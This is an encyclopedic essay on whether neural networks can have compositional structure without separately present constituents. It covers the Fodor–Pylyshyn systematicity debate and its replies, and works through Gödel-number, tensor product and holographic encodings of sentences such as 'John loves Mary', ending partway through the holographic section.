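# Compositional structure in neural networks without separable constituents

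## What it means for a representation to have parts

A complex representation has compositional structure when its meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and on how those parts are combined. The meaning of "John loves Mary", for example, depends on what each word means and on which name comes first, so swapping the names changes the meaning. Artificial neural networks, which underlie present-day language models, represent a sentence as a list of numbers, and there may be no number or group of numbers in the list that stands for John alone. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued since the late 1980s about whether such a list can still have compositional structure. The debate began with the human mind, which is why much of its vocabulary concerns thoughts as well as sentences.

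### Constituents

A representation is anything with a meaning, such as a word, a map, a photograph or, on a view common in cognitive science, certain brain states. The word "Mary" is a single type, and each written or spoken instance of it is a token of that type. To token a representation is to produce an instance of it in ink, in sound, or in the state of a brain or a machine.

The constituents of a complex representation are the parts that have meanings of their own and contribute them to the whole. Michael Rescorla, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, gives the example of "John ran and Mary jumped". "John ran" is a constituent of that sentence. "Ran and Mary" is also part of the sentence, but it has no interpretation, so it is not a constituent. The parts of a representation do not have to lie side by side. Lormand (1991) points out in *Connectionist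 Languages of Thought* that a written sentence has its parts in space and a spoken one has them in time.

A system of representations is compositional if the meaning of each complex representation is a function of the meanings of its constituents and their arrangement. The arrangement matters because "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same constituents but different meanings. A representation of either sentence therefore has to record who loves whom, or more generally which "filler" occupies which "role". The constituents also have to keep their meanings across contexts. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, whose *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) set off the dispute over networks, require a word to make roughly the same contribution to meaning wherever it occurs. They make an exception for idioms, since knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean does little to help someone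 understand "the man kicked the bucket".

Compositionality would explain two abilities that people seem to have. One is productivity, the ability to form an unlimited range of thoughts or sentences from a limited stock of elements. Someone who can think that John loves Mary's sister can also think that John loves Mary's sister's neighbour, and the series has no last member. In practice, limited lifespan and memory keep anyone from getting very far along it, so sceptics can object that no one has ever displayed an infinite ability.

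Systematicity does not require such an idealisation. A mind is systematic if, when it can think one thought, it can also think that thought's structural variants. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast this with someone who learns English by memorising an enormous phrase book. Such a learner could master any entry without the others, and so might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn expect that animals don't either, so that a creature able to learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle could also learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square. They explain systematicity by proposing that related thoughts, like related sentences, consist of the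 same parts in different arrangements, and they argue from this that the mind, at the level of thoughts, is not a neural network.

### Activation vectors

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit has an activation, which is a number, and each connection has a weight, which determines how strongly activity in one unit raises or lowers activity in the next. The activations of a set of units at one moment, listed in order, form an activation vector. Suppose a network with four units responds to "John loves Mary" with (0.3, −0.8, 0.1, 0.6) and to "Mary loves John" with (−0.2, −0.4, 0.7, 0.1). The vectors differ, so the network distinguishes the two sentences. But deleting the last number from the first vector would not leave "John loves". Real networks may have thousands of units, and looking at their activations is no more informative.

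The simplest way to give activations a meaning is to assign one unit to each thing, such as one to John and another to Mary. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. David Touretzky and Geoffrey Hinton, who built a neural network that interprets if-then rules, define a distributed representation as one in which activity in many units represents each symbol and each unit helps to represent many symbols. Lormand illustrates this by altering a well-known model of reading that had one unit for each word. In the altered version, a pattern over several units represents "RUN", another represents "ANT", and the two patterns share some units. An observer who saw only that a shared unit was active could not tell which of the two words was present.

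Fodor and Pylyshyn show that a representation spread over many units has many parts but need not have constituents. A pattern over a hundred units can stand for John and still be as simple, semantically, as a single unit that stands for John. The hundred activations make up the symbol, much as pen strokes make up a written word, and none of them is itself a symbol.

Sometimes the units do have meanings. A network might represent the concept of a cup by activity over units that stand for finer features, such as having a handle. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that the relation between the concept and these features is a relation between meanings, like the one between "bachelor" and "unmarried man". "Unmarried man" helps to define "bachelor" but is not part of the word, whereas "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary".

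When a researcher writes "John loves Mary" beside a vector, it is easy to mistake the label's constituents for constituents of the vector. But the label plays no part in the network's operation, and the network would go through the same states if the label were erased or replaced. A symbol with a complex meaning need not be complex itself, either. If the letter P abbreviates "John loves Mary", then P means something about John and Mary, but no part of P means anything.

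### The classical requirement

In this debate, "classical" theories hold that the mind works like a conventional computer, by operating on structured symbols. In 1990, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin stated what these theories require of a constituent, in a formula that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. A type of expression such as "Mary" is a classical constituent of a longer type such as "John loves Mary" only if every token of the longer comes with a token of the shorter.

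The "only if" makes this condition necessary but not sufficient. The fragment "ran and Mary" is present whenever "John ran and Mary jumped" is, but it is not a constituent. A classical constituent must both contribute a meaning to the whole and be physically present whenever the whole is. Fodor and Pylyshyn mean "physically" literally. They hold that the part-whole relation among symbols corresponds to a physical relation among brain states, and that the physical properties corresponding to the symbols' structure cause the system to behave as it does. A machine that contained structured symbols but operated without regard to their structure would therefore not be classical.

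A written sentence meets the requirement easily. Nobody can write "John loves Mary" without writing "Mary", and one could cut "Mary" out and paste it at the front. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, give a contrasting example, a picture of a red dog. The phrase "a red dog" represents the same thing, and removing "red" from it leaves "a dog". The colour can't be cut out of the picture this way, because the same patch shows both colour and shape. The picture has parts, and some of them have meanings (one corner may show an ear), but none of them stands for red alone.

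A network could be built like the sentence it represents, with three banks of units, one for each position in the sentence, and the same pattern for John in whichever bank it appears. The vector for "John loves Mary" then has the John pattern in the first bank, and the vector for "Mary loves John" has it in the third. Using the same pattern in both places is essential. Fodor and Pylyshyn consider a scheme with primitive features such as "John-subject" and "Mary-object", and they object that "John-subject" has nothing in common with "John-object" except the spelling of the labels. A system could then have one and lack the other, and the link between the two thoughts about John and Mary would be lost.

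It is harder to say whether a representation has parts when every unit helps represent the whole sentence and no group of units is reserved for a word such as "John." Some computation might still reliably recover "John" from the vector, but philosophers disagree about whether "John" was a constituent of it before then.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Asking whether a network is compositional can mean asking whether it behaves systematically, whether its internal representations have structure, or whether that structure consists of separately present parts. These questions can have different answers. Suppose a phrase book lists every sentence of the form "John loves Mary" for a few hundred names and verbs, each with an arbitrary code number and a translation. A machine that looks sentences up in it will translate "Mary loves John" as well as it translates "John loves Mary".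 Its behaviour over those sentences is perfectly systematic, even though their code numbers have no constituents.

*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) argues that confusion between behaviour and representation is common in machine learning. It notes that Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about representations, but most of the tests that cite it measure behaviour. Psychologists have met the same problem with animals. In one task, an animal sees two matching shapes and has to choose, from two further pairs, the pair that also matches. For years researchers treated success as a sign that the animal grasped the relation "same". Later experiments showed that some animals were responding only to how varied each set of items was, which gives the right answer without comparing one item with another. A system may also fail a behavioural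 test even though one of its components has well-structured representations, because a later component doesn't use them.

Looking inside a network helps, because researchers can often decode properties from its activations, but Vegner and colleagues stress that the network may not rely on those properties. They describe a 2024 experiment in which Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, on problems generated by recombining a set of hidden variables. The variables' values could be decoded from the trained network's activations, but the network did not use them on new problems outside its training range, and it failed those problems. This makes it harder to explain systematic behaviour by structured representations, since a network can in some sense have the structure and still not use it when needed.

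Whether structure requires separately present parts is partly a conceptual question, so behavioural tests alone will not settle it. Fodor and McLaughlin allowed that a distributed representation may have constituents "in an extended sense", but doubted that such constituents could explain systematic thinking. Aydede, in *Language of Thought* (1997), regards separate presence as a detail of implementation. On his view, a system has a language of thought if its representations have the right combinatorial structure and its operations are sensitive to that structure, whether or not the parts are separately present.

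Whether a representation has structure might also depend on the network that uses it. There are endlessly many ways to write a vector as a sum of other vectors, and the vector's numbers alone don't determine which sum separates John from Mary. If one network's weights respond to that breakdown and another's do not, the same vector could be structured in the first network and unstructured in the second.

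## Philosophical arguments: does systematic thought need separately present constituents?

The main argument that systematic thought needs separately present constituents comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn, who compare two toy machines. One writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q ("P and Q") appears there, it writes P. The other is a network of nodes, each a unit or group of units with its own meaning. One node means "A&B", another means "A", and activity in the first excites the second. Both machines can infer A from A&B. The tape machine's "A&B" contains an "A", and the same rule works for "C&D" or any other conjunction. The network's A&B node contains no "A", and the inference depends on one particular connection, which a network could have without having the matching one for C&D.

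Fodor and Pylyshyn think that such gaps would be normal in a mind made of nodes. There could be a mind that inferred P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", or one that drew such inferences only from premises it had acquired on a Tuesday. Nobody has ever met one. In steps, the argument is:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John, and anyone who can draw an inference can draw others of the same logical form.
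2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to describe a mechanism that makes minds systematic.
3. Symbols with classical constituents, together with processes that respond to the symbols' structure, are such a mechanism.
4. A network whose representations have no constituents is not, because its having a representation of one thought does nothing to ensure that it has a representation of the other.
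5. Nobody knows of any other mechanism.
6. So a network that explains systematicity has to contain symbols with classical constituents.

This leaves connectionists, the researchers who model the mind with neural networks, with a dilemma. A network without classical constituents fails to explain systematicity and is the wrong theory of thought, while a network with them merely implements a symbol system, as a chip implements a program. Fodor and Pylyshyn do not object to networks as a theory of how the brain runs its symbols. They argue that many of the advantages connectionists claim for networks, such as speed and resistance to damage, belong to this lower level and so are not evidence about whether thoughts have constituents.

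The argument's force comes from the demand for a mechanism. A connectionist could choose to build only networks that have both the John-loves-Mary node and the Mary-loves-John node. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that someone would still have to explain how nature comes to produce only such networks.

Lormand considers two ways of avoiding this demand. The first is to hold, as some philosophers do, that systematicity is true by definition, because we would not credit anyone with the thought that John loves Mary unless they could also think that Mary loves John. Lormand replies that we can use the word "pseudothought" for a state that is just like a thought but lacks the systematic relations. We would then have to explain why people have so many thoughts and no pseudothoughts. The second way is to appeal to evolution. An insect might have just four thoughts (that warm food, cold food, warm water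 or cold water is near), all supplied by natural selection. But people have vast numbers of thoughts, which differ from person to person, so evolution can't have supplied them one by one and would have to have supplied something that generates them.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, finds a flaw in the structure of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. They begin with networks that have one unit per concept, then say that nothing changes if a pattern over many units replaces each single unit. Those two cases cover every network, so the argument, if it worked, would show that no network has compositional representations. But everyone in the dispute agrees that some do, since a network can implement a Turing machine (an idealised computer with a tape), and a Turing machine can run a symbol system.

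Fodor and Pylyshyn exempt such networks in their conclusion, but Chalmers objects that nothing in their reasoning justifies the exemption. He compares them to a scientist who claims to prove from general chemistry that life could not have arisen on any planet. When reminded of the Earth, she says her proof applies to every planet except the Earth. But if she revises the proof to allow for life on Earth, it may also allow for life on other planets.

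The argument can also be read as a claim about all systems without classical constituents, rather than about networks as such. This reading, which the numbered version follows, gives a good reason to exempt networks that implement symbol systems, since they have classical constituents. Chalmers thinks this reading begs the question, because it assumes that only classical constituents can make thought systematic. The fifth premise, that nobody knows of any other mechanism, is less blatant than assuming there is none, but the argument depends almost entirely on it.

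Chalmers traces the mistake to the idea that each concept has its own fixed units. If John, Mary and loving each did, a network could represent "John loves Mary" only by activating all three sets of units, and it would represent "Mary loves John" in exactly the same way. A computer avoids this problem because it can write the symbol for John in different places at different times. A network can also avoid it by varying the pattern for John according to John's role in the sentence, even if all these patterns use the same units.

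Lormand defends Fodor and Pylyshyn against the charge that they had no argument for extending their conclusion to distributed representations. On Lormand's reading, they argue that if each node is replaced with a group of nodes, a network with one group still need not have another. This is true of separate groups. But when two thoughts are patterns over the same units, a network that can have one already has the hardware for the other. The network must still be able to produce both patterns. Lormand calls ensuring this a programming problem, and Fodor and Pylyshyn gave no reason to think that it has no general solution.

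### Parts that can be recovered but are not present

A solution would need patterns that carry the structure of a sentence without containing its words. *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (van Gelder, 1989) describes such representations. It defines a compositional scheme as having primitive types, a (usually unlimited) range of complex types, and rules that determine which types are constituents of which. This definition doesn't specify what a token of a complex type looks like.

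In a concatenative scheme, every complex token contains a token of each of its constituents, as the classical view requires. A functionally compositional scheme needs only general and reliable procedures for building a complex token from its constituents and recovering them from it. A scheme can therefore be functionally compositional without being concatenative.

Van Gelder's illustration is Gödel numbering, a technique from logic that turns a whole formula into a single number. It also works for sentences. Suppose the code for "John" is 2, for "loves" 3 and for "Mary" 4, and the first, second and third positions in the sentence have the prime numbers 2, 3 and 5. The sentence's number is the product of these primes, each raised to the power of the code for the word in that position.

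- John loves Mary: 2² × 3³ × 5⁴ = 4 × 27 × 625 = 67,500
- Mary loves John: 2⁴ × 3³ × 5² = 16 × 27 × 25 = 10,800

The first sentence can be recovered by factorising 67,500. It can be divided by 2 twice, giving 33,750 and then 16,875, which is odd, so the first word has the code 2 and is "John". Dividing 16,875 by 3 works three times and leaves 625, so the second word is "loves". The remaining 625 is 5 × 5 × 5 × 5, so the third word is "Mary". Every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation, so no number can encode two different sentences.

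The numeral 67,500 has no 2, 3 or 4 in it. Van Gelder's own example is 1944, which encodes a formula whose two symbols have the codes 3 and 5. He points out that every written 5 has a flat top, while nothing in 1944 does. The digits of 67,500 are parts of the numeral but not constituents, because the 6, for example, doesn't stand for any word.

Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed that a representation without classical constituents must be unstructured. Van Gelder replies that they overlooked representations that have structure without such constituents. In some networks, sentences with similar grammar get similar activation vectors, and a process could respond to those similarities. He admits that connectionists had hardly begun to build such processes. Five years later, *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), which van Gelder wrote with Lars Niklasson, still found it generally unclear whether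 the proposed networks met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

### Must a network unpack its codes before using them?

Lormand accepts that van Gelder's codes have no constituents but doubts that anyone could think with them. If little people in the head wrote sentences on tiny blackboards and ran out of room, they could store short abbreviations instead. But to reason about a stored belief, they would have to expand its abbreviation into a full sentence, so they would still need a language with parts. Lormand thinks van Gelder's networks are in the same position. The alternative is to connect the abbreviations directly, so that one triggers another, but then each connection would handle only one case. Someone who had learned to look for the cup when the coffee was in it would not thereby know to look for the bag when the tea was in it.

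The Gödel codes show that these are not the only possibilities. Multiplying by 4 turns any sentence with "John" as its subject into the same sentence with "Mary" as its subject, whatever the verb and object are. So 67,500, the code for "John loves Mary", becomes 270,000, the code for "Mary loves Mary". This general rule applies directly to the whole code, without any factoring. Swapping the subject and object, however, does take some factoring, because the multiplier depends on which names the sentence contains.

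Whether networks can learn useful operations of this kind is an empirical question. In a small example from Chalmers, a network turned encoded active sentences into encoded passive ones without first extracting the words. This refutes the claim that structure-sensitive processing always requires unpacking the encoding, but it doesn't show how much of human reasoning could work the same way.

Another objection to van Gelder is that the distinction between the two kinds of compositionality either collapses or gives connectionists no alternative to a language of thought. Which of these happens depends on what it means for a complex token to contain its constituents. If it means that the constituents are neighbouring pieces, like words on a page, then representations can be built in other ways, but a language of thought never required neighbouring pieces. An ordinary computer is still a classical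 machine when it scatters the parts of an expression across its memory and tracks them by address.

Van Gelder's official definition is broader: some "part or feature" of the complex token must count as a token of the constituent. Every compositional encoding might meet this definition. The number 67,500 is divisible by 4 but not by 8, and so are the codes of all other sentences with "John" as their subject. If a machine responds to this feature, perhaps the feature is a token of "John" after all. Without such features, a process would have nothing to respond to, and systematicity would be left unexplained.

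Van Gelder has a reasonable answer to this, although it has a drawback. The code is divisible by 4 but not by 8 when "John" is the subject, and by 25 but not by 125 when "John" is the object. Taken by themselves, these are two different properties of numbers, and neither looks like a second copy of the other. Both count as "John" because the factoring procedure reads the exponent 2 off each of them. The distinction therefore holds, since a written sentence contains the same mark wherever "John" occurs and a Gödel number doesn't. But the codes then resemble the features "John-subject" and "John-object", which Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected because nothing but their labels connected them. In the Gödel scheme, a procedure connects them rather than a shared part, so a network without that procedure would have no basis for treating the two as the same person.

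### What makes a system classical

Aydede thinks that van Gelder's codes would vindicate the language of thought if they work, because he regards the separate presence of constituents as a detail of implementation. Fodor and Pylyshyn define a classical system by just two conditions, combinatorial structure and operations sensitive to it, and the traditional arguments for a language of thought support nothing more specific. A network that met both conditions without separate constituents would be a new and interesting kind of classical system, not a rival to one.

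According to Aydede, the definition requires parts to be separately present because Fodor and McLaughlin believed that an operation could not be sensitive to parts that weren't there. Aydede points out that this is a claim about what is physically possible, and that they treat it as obvious instead of arguing for it. He concludes that nobody has shown whether structure-sensitive processing requires separately present parts.

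Van Gelder had already considered the suggestion that separate presence is only an implementation detail, and thought it gave up too much of the classical theory. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, defined a symbol structure as a set of symbol tokens in some physical relation to each other, and tokens must exist to stand in a relation. Classical theories also use the tokens to explain behaviour, since the tokens' physical properties are supposed to cause what the system does. A theorist who gives up separately present tokens needs another explanation of how structure affects behaviour.

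Much of this disagreement is about the word "classical". Aydede and van Gelder could agree on every fact about a network and still disagree about whether it had a language of thought. But both deny that anyone has shown that systematic thought needs separately present constituents.

Lormand illustrates the issue with a drinks machine borrowed from the philosopher Martin Davies. The machine gives coffee for round coins and tea for square ones, and adds milk if the coin is red but not if it is blue. Suppose that inserting a coin gives the machine a "thought" about what the customer wants. The machine has a separate mechanism for each shape and each colour, so if it can handle round red coins (coffee with milk) and square blue ones (tea without), it must also be able to handle round blue and square red ones. These mechanisms make its "thoughts" systematic, even though a coin's shape and colour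 are not parts that can be separated from each other.

Davies counts the coin's shape and colour as syntactic parts. Lormand does not, because they are in the same place, so he accepts that systematicity can be explained without a language of thought. But he doubts that the method could be extended very far. An English speaker knows tens of thousands of words, can combine almost any two of them, and easily understands sentences of twenty words or more. A coin has only a few properties that can vary independently, and it can't be red twice, whereas a sentence can mention love twice ("John loves Mary more than Sally loves Harry"). Any network that encodes sentences without separate parts has to meet these serious demands, but they concern capacity, not whether such an encoding is possible in principle.

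Chalmers also objects to the word "merely" in "merely implements a symbol system". Behaviourists could have told the first cognitive psychologists that their theory was defective if it ignored conditioning, and merely implemented behaviourism if it accounted for it. That argument wrongly treats conditioning as the whole of psychology. Compositionality is likewise only one aspect of the mind, and has little to do with perception, motor control or judgements of similarity. A network might therefore handle sentences just as a classical theory predicts and still provide a new theory of nearly everything else.

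### Do symbols guarantee systematicity?

In their attack on Paul Smolensky's vector encodings, Fodor and McLaughlin made the demand for a mechanism stricter. They wrote that connectionists had to show how systematicity could be a law, not just that a network could be systematic, since the same kind of network could just as easily be wired to be unsystematic.

Chalmers calls this a red herring. A human brain would also stop being systematic if its wiring were different enough, and nobody concludes from this that human systematicity is an accident. The relevant test is whether a normal brain would still become systematic if it developed in a different environment. A complete connectionist theory would therefore have to identify a property that makes networks systematic and explain why normal development always produces it. Chalmers concedes that connectionists had made progress only on the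 first of these.

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa went further and argued that classical theories fail the same test. In *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) set out his reasoning with the example of a Turing machine that has symbols for John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but not the reverse of any of them. The machine is fully compositional, because the meaningful parts of each sentence and their arrangement determine what the sentence means. Yet it can represent that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John.

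One could add a rule that any name may go in any position. Aizawa compares this to Ptolemy's explanation of why Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre, so he had to add a special assumption that tied the two planets' motion to the Sun's. Copernicus's system does not need this assumption, because both planets orbit closer to the Sun than the Earth does. A classical theory with an added rule relies on a special assumption as Ptolemy's did, and so does a connectionist theory that adds some property to make its networks systematic.

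Requiring a grammar with recursive rules, which can apply to their own results, doesn't help either. Such a grammar may guarantee that a system able to represent a sentence can also represent its negation, and the negation of that, but it doesn't guarantee that the system can represent the sentence with its names swapped.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, restate the standard answer that symbol systems are systematic by default. Suppose a system represents "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" as I(a, b, c). Under the simplest rule, any three terms can follow I, so I(b, a, c) and every other arrangement are also well formed. A designer could exclude some arrangements only by sorting the terms into classes and specifying where each class may go, which would complicate the rule and require a justification. They argue that networks have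 no such default, because representing that Ann introduced Bill to Claire doesn't require a network to represent Ann, Bill and Claire as such.

Goodale and Mascarenhas add a thought experiment about explanation, in which a group of minds shares a language with exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. The most efficient way to store this language may be as a plain list. The list describes each mind correctly, but it doesn't explain why every mind has all four sentences rather than only three. An analysis into two names and a relation does explain this. They therefore do not think that good behaviour alone could meet the challenge. They also report that a network trained specifically to be compositional still made unsystematic errors.

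The default answer is good, but it changes the argument. Fodor and McLaughlin wanted an architecture that makes systematicity necessary. A default only makes it the simplest case, and what is simplest depends on which categories one starts with. The rule for "introduced" is short because it treats all names as a single category. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence from the psychologist Steven Pinker that children never go through a stage of treating subject noun phrases differently from object noun phrases. If so, human minds do have the single category, but this does not follow from their having symbols.

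Networks can have defaults too. Goodale and Mascarenhas themselves allow that connectionists can explain systematicity with enough mathematical ingenuity and strong constraints on a network's architecture. The two approaches can then be compared by how much each must assume, whether a short rule in a symbol system or a built-in constraint in a network. Steven Phillips and William Wilson were dissatisfied with the appeal to defaults, so they looked for a stricter classical theory in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structure-preserving relations.

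### Fuzzy variable binding

The philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that modern networks are a working example of the third option that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought nobody had. In his conference slides *Compositionality Without Classical Constituency* (2022), he contrasts two ways of forming the representation RED CUBE. In the classical way, a system that tokens RED CUBE also tokens RED and CUBE. In the other, which he calls "derivation", a function takes RED and CUBE and produces a new representation that need not contain either.

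Millière thinks that transformers do something like this through an approximate form of variable binding. A variable is a slot, such as the subject of "loves", and binding it means putting a value in the slot. In a conventional program, the slot contains either John or Mary. A transformer instead uses attention, which updates each word's vector by adding information from other words' vectors, in proportions that the network computes for each sentence. Attention might add a lot of information from "John" to the vector for "loves", and a little from "Mary". The binding is "soft" or "fuzzy" because it comes in degrees, and the result is one blended vector rather than a row of separate symbols.

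Millière's description of this has changed. The 2022 slides conclude that "compositionality does not require constituent structure". *The AI Compositionality Debate*, an excerpt from a 2024 review by Millière and Cameron Buckner, raises the possibility that networks have "non-classical constituent structure", and adds that behavioural evidence alone can't show whether they have this or a language of thought. The abstract of Millière's 2025 talk at the Australian National University says that mechanistic evidence points to computations over "representations with constituent structure", but still denies that the constituents are discrete symbols.

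Millière may have changed his vocabulary more than his view. In the slides, "constituent structure" seems to mean classical constituents, which he has denied throughout. In the talk, it also covers vectors whose constituents are not separately present. But the new wording makes it harder to distinguish his position from Aydede's. A transformer meets both of Aydede's conditions for a language of thought if its representations have constituent structure and its computations are sensitive to that structure. Millière can still say that it is not a classical architecture, but only by making separate, discrete symbols part of what "classical" means, as van Gelder did.

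### Which premises survive

The premises that thought is systematic and that a theory of the mind should explain why have largely survived the debate. Van Gelder, Chalmers and Aizawa argue about what would count as an explanation, and none of them needs to deny that thought is systematic. The premise that classical symbols supply the explanation survives in a weaker form. Symbols make systematicity easy to achieve but don't guarantee it, since Aizawa's machine has classical constituents and is unsystematic.

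Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that a network of unstructured nodes gives no reason to expect systematic thought, but wrong to extend this to every network without classical constituents. A code can encode a structure that can be recovered from it without containing that structure's parts.

The dilemma now depends on the remaining premise, that nobody knows of another mechanism. The drinks machine is a tiny example of one. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) maintains that neural networks still lack human-like systematic compositionality, and Goodale and Mascarenhas agree that the challenge remains unmet, while Millière thinks that transformers have met it. It would help to have an explicit method for encoding sentences of any length as vectors and recovering the words, along with operations that can use the vectors directly, since no argument from the definition of a constituent will settle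 the question.

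## Mathematical constructions: tensor products and compressed encodings

The best-known method of this kind is the tensor product representation, which Smolensky developed in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn and set out in full in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). It solves a problem that arises when a network combines vectors by adding them. Suppose John is (2, 1) and Mary is (1, 3). Their sum is (3, 4) in either order, so it records that both people are in the sentence but not who loves whom. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) call this difficulty by its standard name, the binding problem. A network must track which item goes with which position, or it will confuse 4 − 7 with 7 − 4.

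Smolensky's solution is to give the roles vectors of their own. The encoding multiplies each filler by its role and adds up the results:

S = Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. A filler with n numbers and a role with m numbers therefore give a table, or matrix, with n rows and m columns.

Let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1), and leave out the verb for now. "John loves Mary" is then the sum of two matrices:

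- John as subject: rows (2, 2) and (1, 1)
- Mary as object: rows (1, −1) and (3, −3)
- John loves Mary: rows (3, 1) and (4, −2)

For "Mary loves John", Mary as subject has rows (1, 1) and (3, 3), and John as object has rows (2, −2) and (1, −1). The sum has rows (3, −1) and (4, 2), so the two sentences now have different codes.

In a network, each of the four entries is the activation of one unit. No entry comes from John alone. The 3 at the top left of "John loves Mary" is 2 from John plus 1 from Mary, and the other entries also combine values from both names. Neither (2, 1) nor (1, 3) appears as a row or a column. The first column is (3, 4) in both sentences, the sum of the two names. The second column is John minus Mary in one sentence and Mary minus John in the other, so only this column shows who loves whom.

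Other role vectors would keep the names separate. If the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), "John loves Mary" has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). The first column now represents only John and the second only Mary, as in a network with a separate group of units for each position. Smolensky shows that nearly all earlier networks for structured data were special cases of the tensor product, and many of them separated positions in this way. For example, NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English, had a separate group of units for each of seven letter positions.

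The mixed matrix contains the same information as the separated one, since its columns are the sum and the difference of the two banks. Smolensky points out that if each unit's activation is a weighted sum of its inputs, networks with separated and mixed codes behave in exactly corresponding ways. Giving John his own units therefore doesn't change what a linear network can compute about him. The two kinds of network do differ in how damage affects them and in what they can learn, and the correspondence fails if the units are nonlinear.

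### Recovering and rearranging the parts

Extracting a filler from the matrix is called unbinding. It uses a vector that gives 1 when multiplied by the wanted role and 0 when multiplied by any other role in the structure. (To multiply two vectors in this sense, multiply their matching numbers and add up the results.) For the subject this unbinding vector is (½, ½), and for the object it is (½, −½). Multiplying each row of "John loves Mary" by the subject's unbinding vector gives:

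- First row: 3 × ½ + 1 × ½ = 2
- Second row: 4 × ½ − 2 × ½ = 1

The result is (2, 1), the vector for John. The object's unbinding vector gives 3 × ½ − 1 × ½ = 1 and 4 × ½ + 2 × ½ = 3, so the result is (1, 3), the vector for Mary. Unbinding recovers both vectors exactly, although neither was separately present.

Smolensky proves that unbinding is always exact when the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. At most two vectors of two numbers can be independent. The example has no verb because a third role would require role vectors with at least three numbers.

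A shortcut is to use the role vector itself for unbinding. Here the subject role (1, 1) gives (4, 2), which is John doubled. This works because the two roles are at right angles. If the object role were (1, 0), the shortcut would give (5, 5), which is two parts John and one part Mary. The exact method would still work, because (1, 1) and (1, 0) are independent.

The matrix also shows which role John fills. Subtracting one fifth of the second row from three fifths of the first cancels Mary and leaves (1, 1), the subject role. For "John loves John", this calculation gives the sum of the two roles.

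Some operations don't require unbinding. Reversing the sign of the second column swaps the two role vectors and leaves the fillers unchanged, so it turns "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John" and works the same way for any other pair of names. There was no such rule for the Gödel codes. Smolensky proves similar results for lists and trees. One fixed linear operation removes the first item of any list and moves the rest up a place, and another replaces any tree with its left branch.

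Shared parts also limit what a network can do with the codes. If the verb fills one role and the noun another, the code for "kick the bucket" exactly equals the code for "kick the ball" plus the code for "carry the bucket" minus the code for "carry the ball". So when a network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, its responses to those other three phrases determine its response to "kick the bucket".

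Smolensky, whose examples are strings of letters rather than phrases, treats this as a limit on memory, because the network can't store an arbitrary response to each item. It couldn't learn, for example, that "kick the bucket" means to die. But the same limit makes the network systematic, since it can't handle three of the phrases correctly and treat the fourth as an unrelated item. A nonlinear network can learn the idiom, but it isn't guaranteed to be systematic.

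### Overloading and nesting

A network with one bank of units per position reaches its capacity abruptly. If it has seven banks, it cannot store an eighth item. A tensor product code can keep adding items, but they interfere with each other more as their number grows. Smolensky calls this graceful saturation.

To estimate the interference, he assumes that the role vectors are random and that unbinding uses the shortcut. As more items are stored, the expected interference eventually becomes as large as the signal. The number of items at which this happens grows with the square root of the number of components in each role vector. For 1,000 components, his formula gives about 40 items. He considers this estimate conservative because it adds up the sizes of the errors, whereas in practice positive and negative errors partly cancel.

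Nesting is a more serious problem. In "Bill thinks that John loves Mary", John is the subject of a clause that is itself the object of "thinks". One natural encoding multiplies John's vector by the vectors for both roles, which gives a three-dimensional block of numbers instead of a flat table. Each further level multiplies the size again, so if all the vectors have 100 numbers, a simple sentence takes 10,000 units, a sentence with one embedded clause takes a million, and one with two levels of embedding takes 100 million. People easily understand sentences with multiple levels of nesting, so a theory of thought can't rely on codes that grow this fast.

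### Holographic reduced representations

Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, which date from the early 1990s, keep every code the same size by binding a filler to a role with circular convolution, which turns two vectors of n numbers into one vector of n numbers. One way to calculate it is by adding up each diagonal of the tensor product table, wrapping round at the edges.

Take the filler (1, 2, 0) and the role (0, 1, 1). Their table has rows (0, 1, 1), (0, 2, 2) and (0, 0, 0). Each number in the result is the sum of three entries:

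- First number: row 1, column 1; row 2, column 3; row 3, column 2. 0 + 2 + 0 = 2
- Second number: row 1, column 2; row 2, column 1; row 3, column 3. 1 + 0 + 0 = 1
- Third number: row 1, column 3; row 2, column 2; row 3, column 1. 1 + 2 + 0 = 3

The code is (2, 1, 3). A sentence's code is the sum of several such codes, so it also has three numbers and can serve as a filler in a longer sentence without taking up more units.

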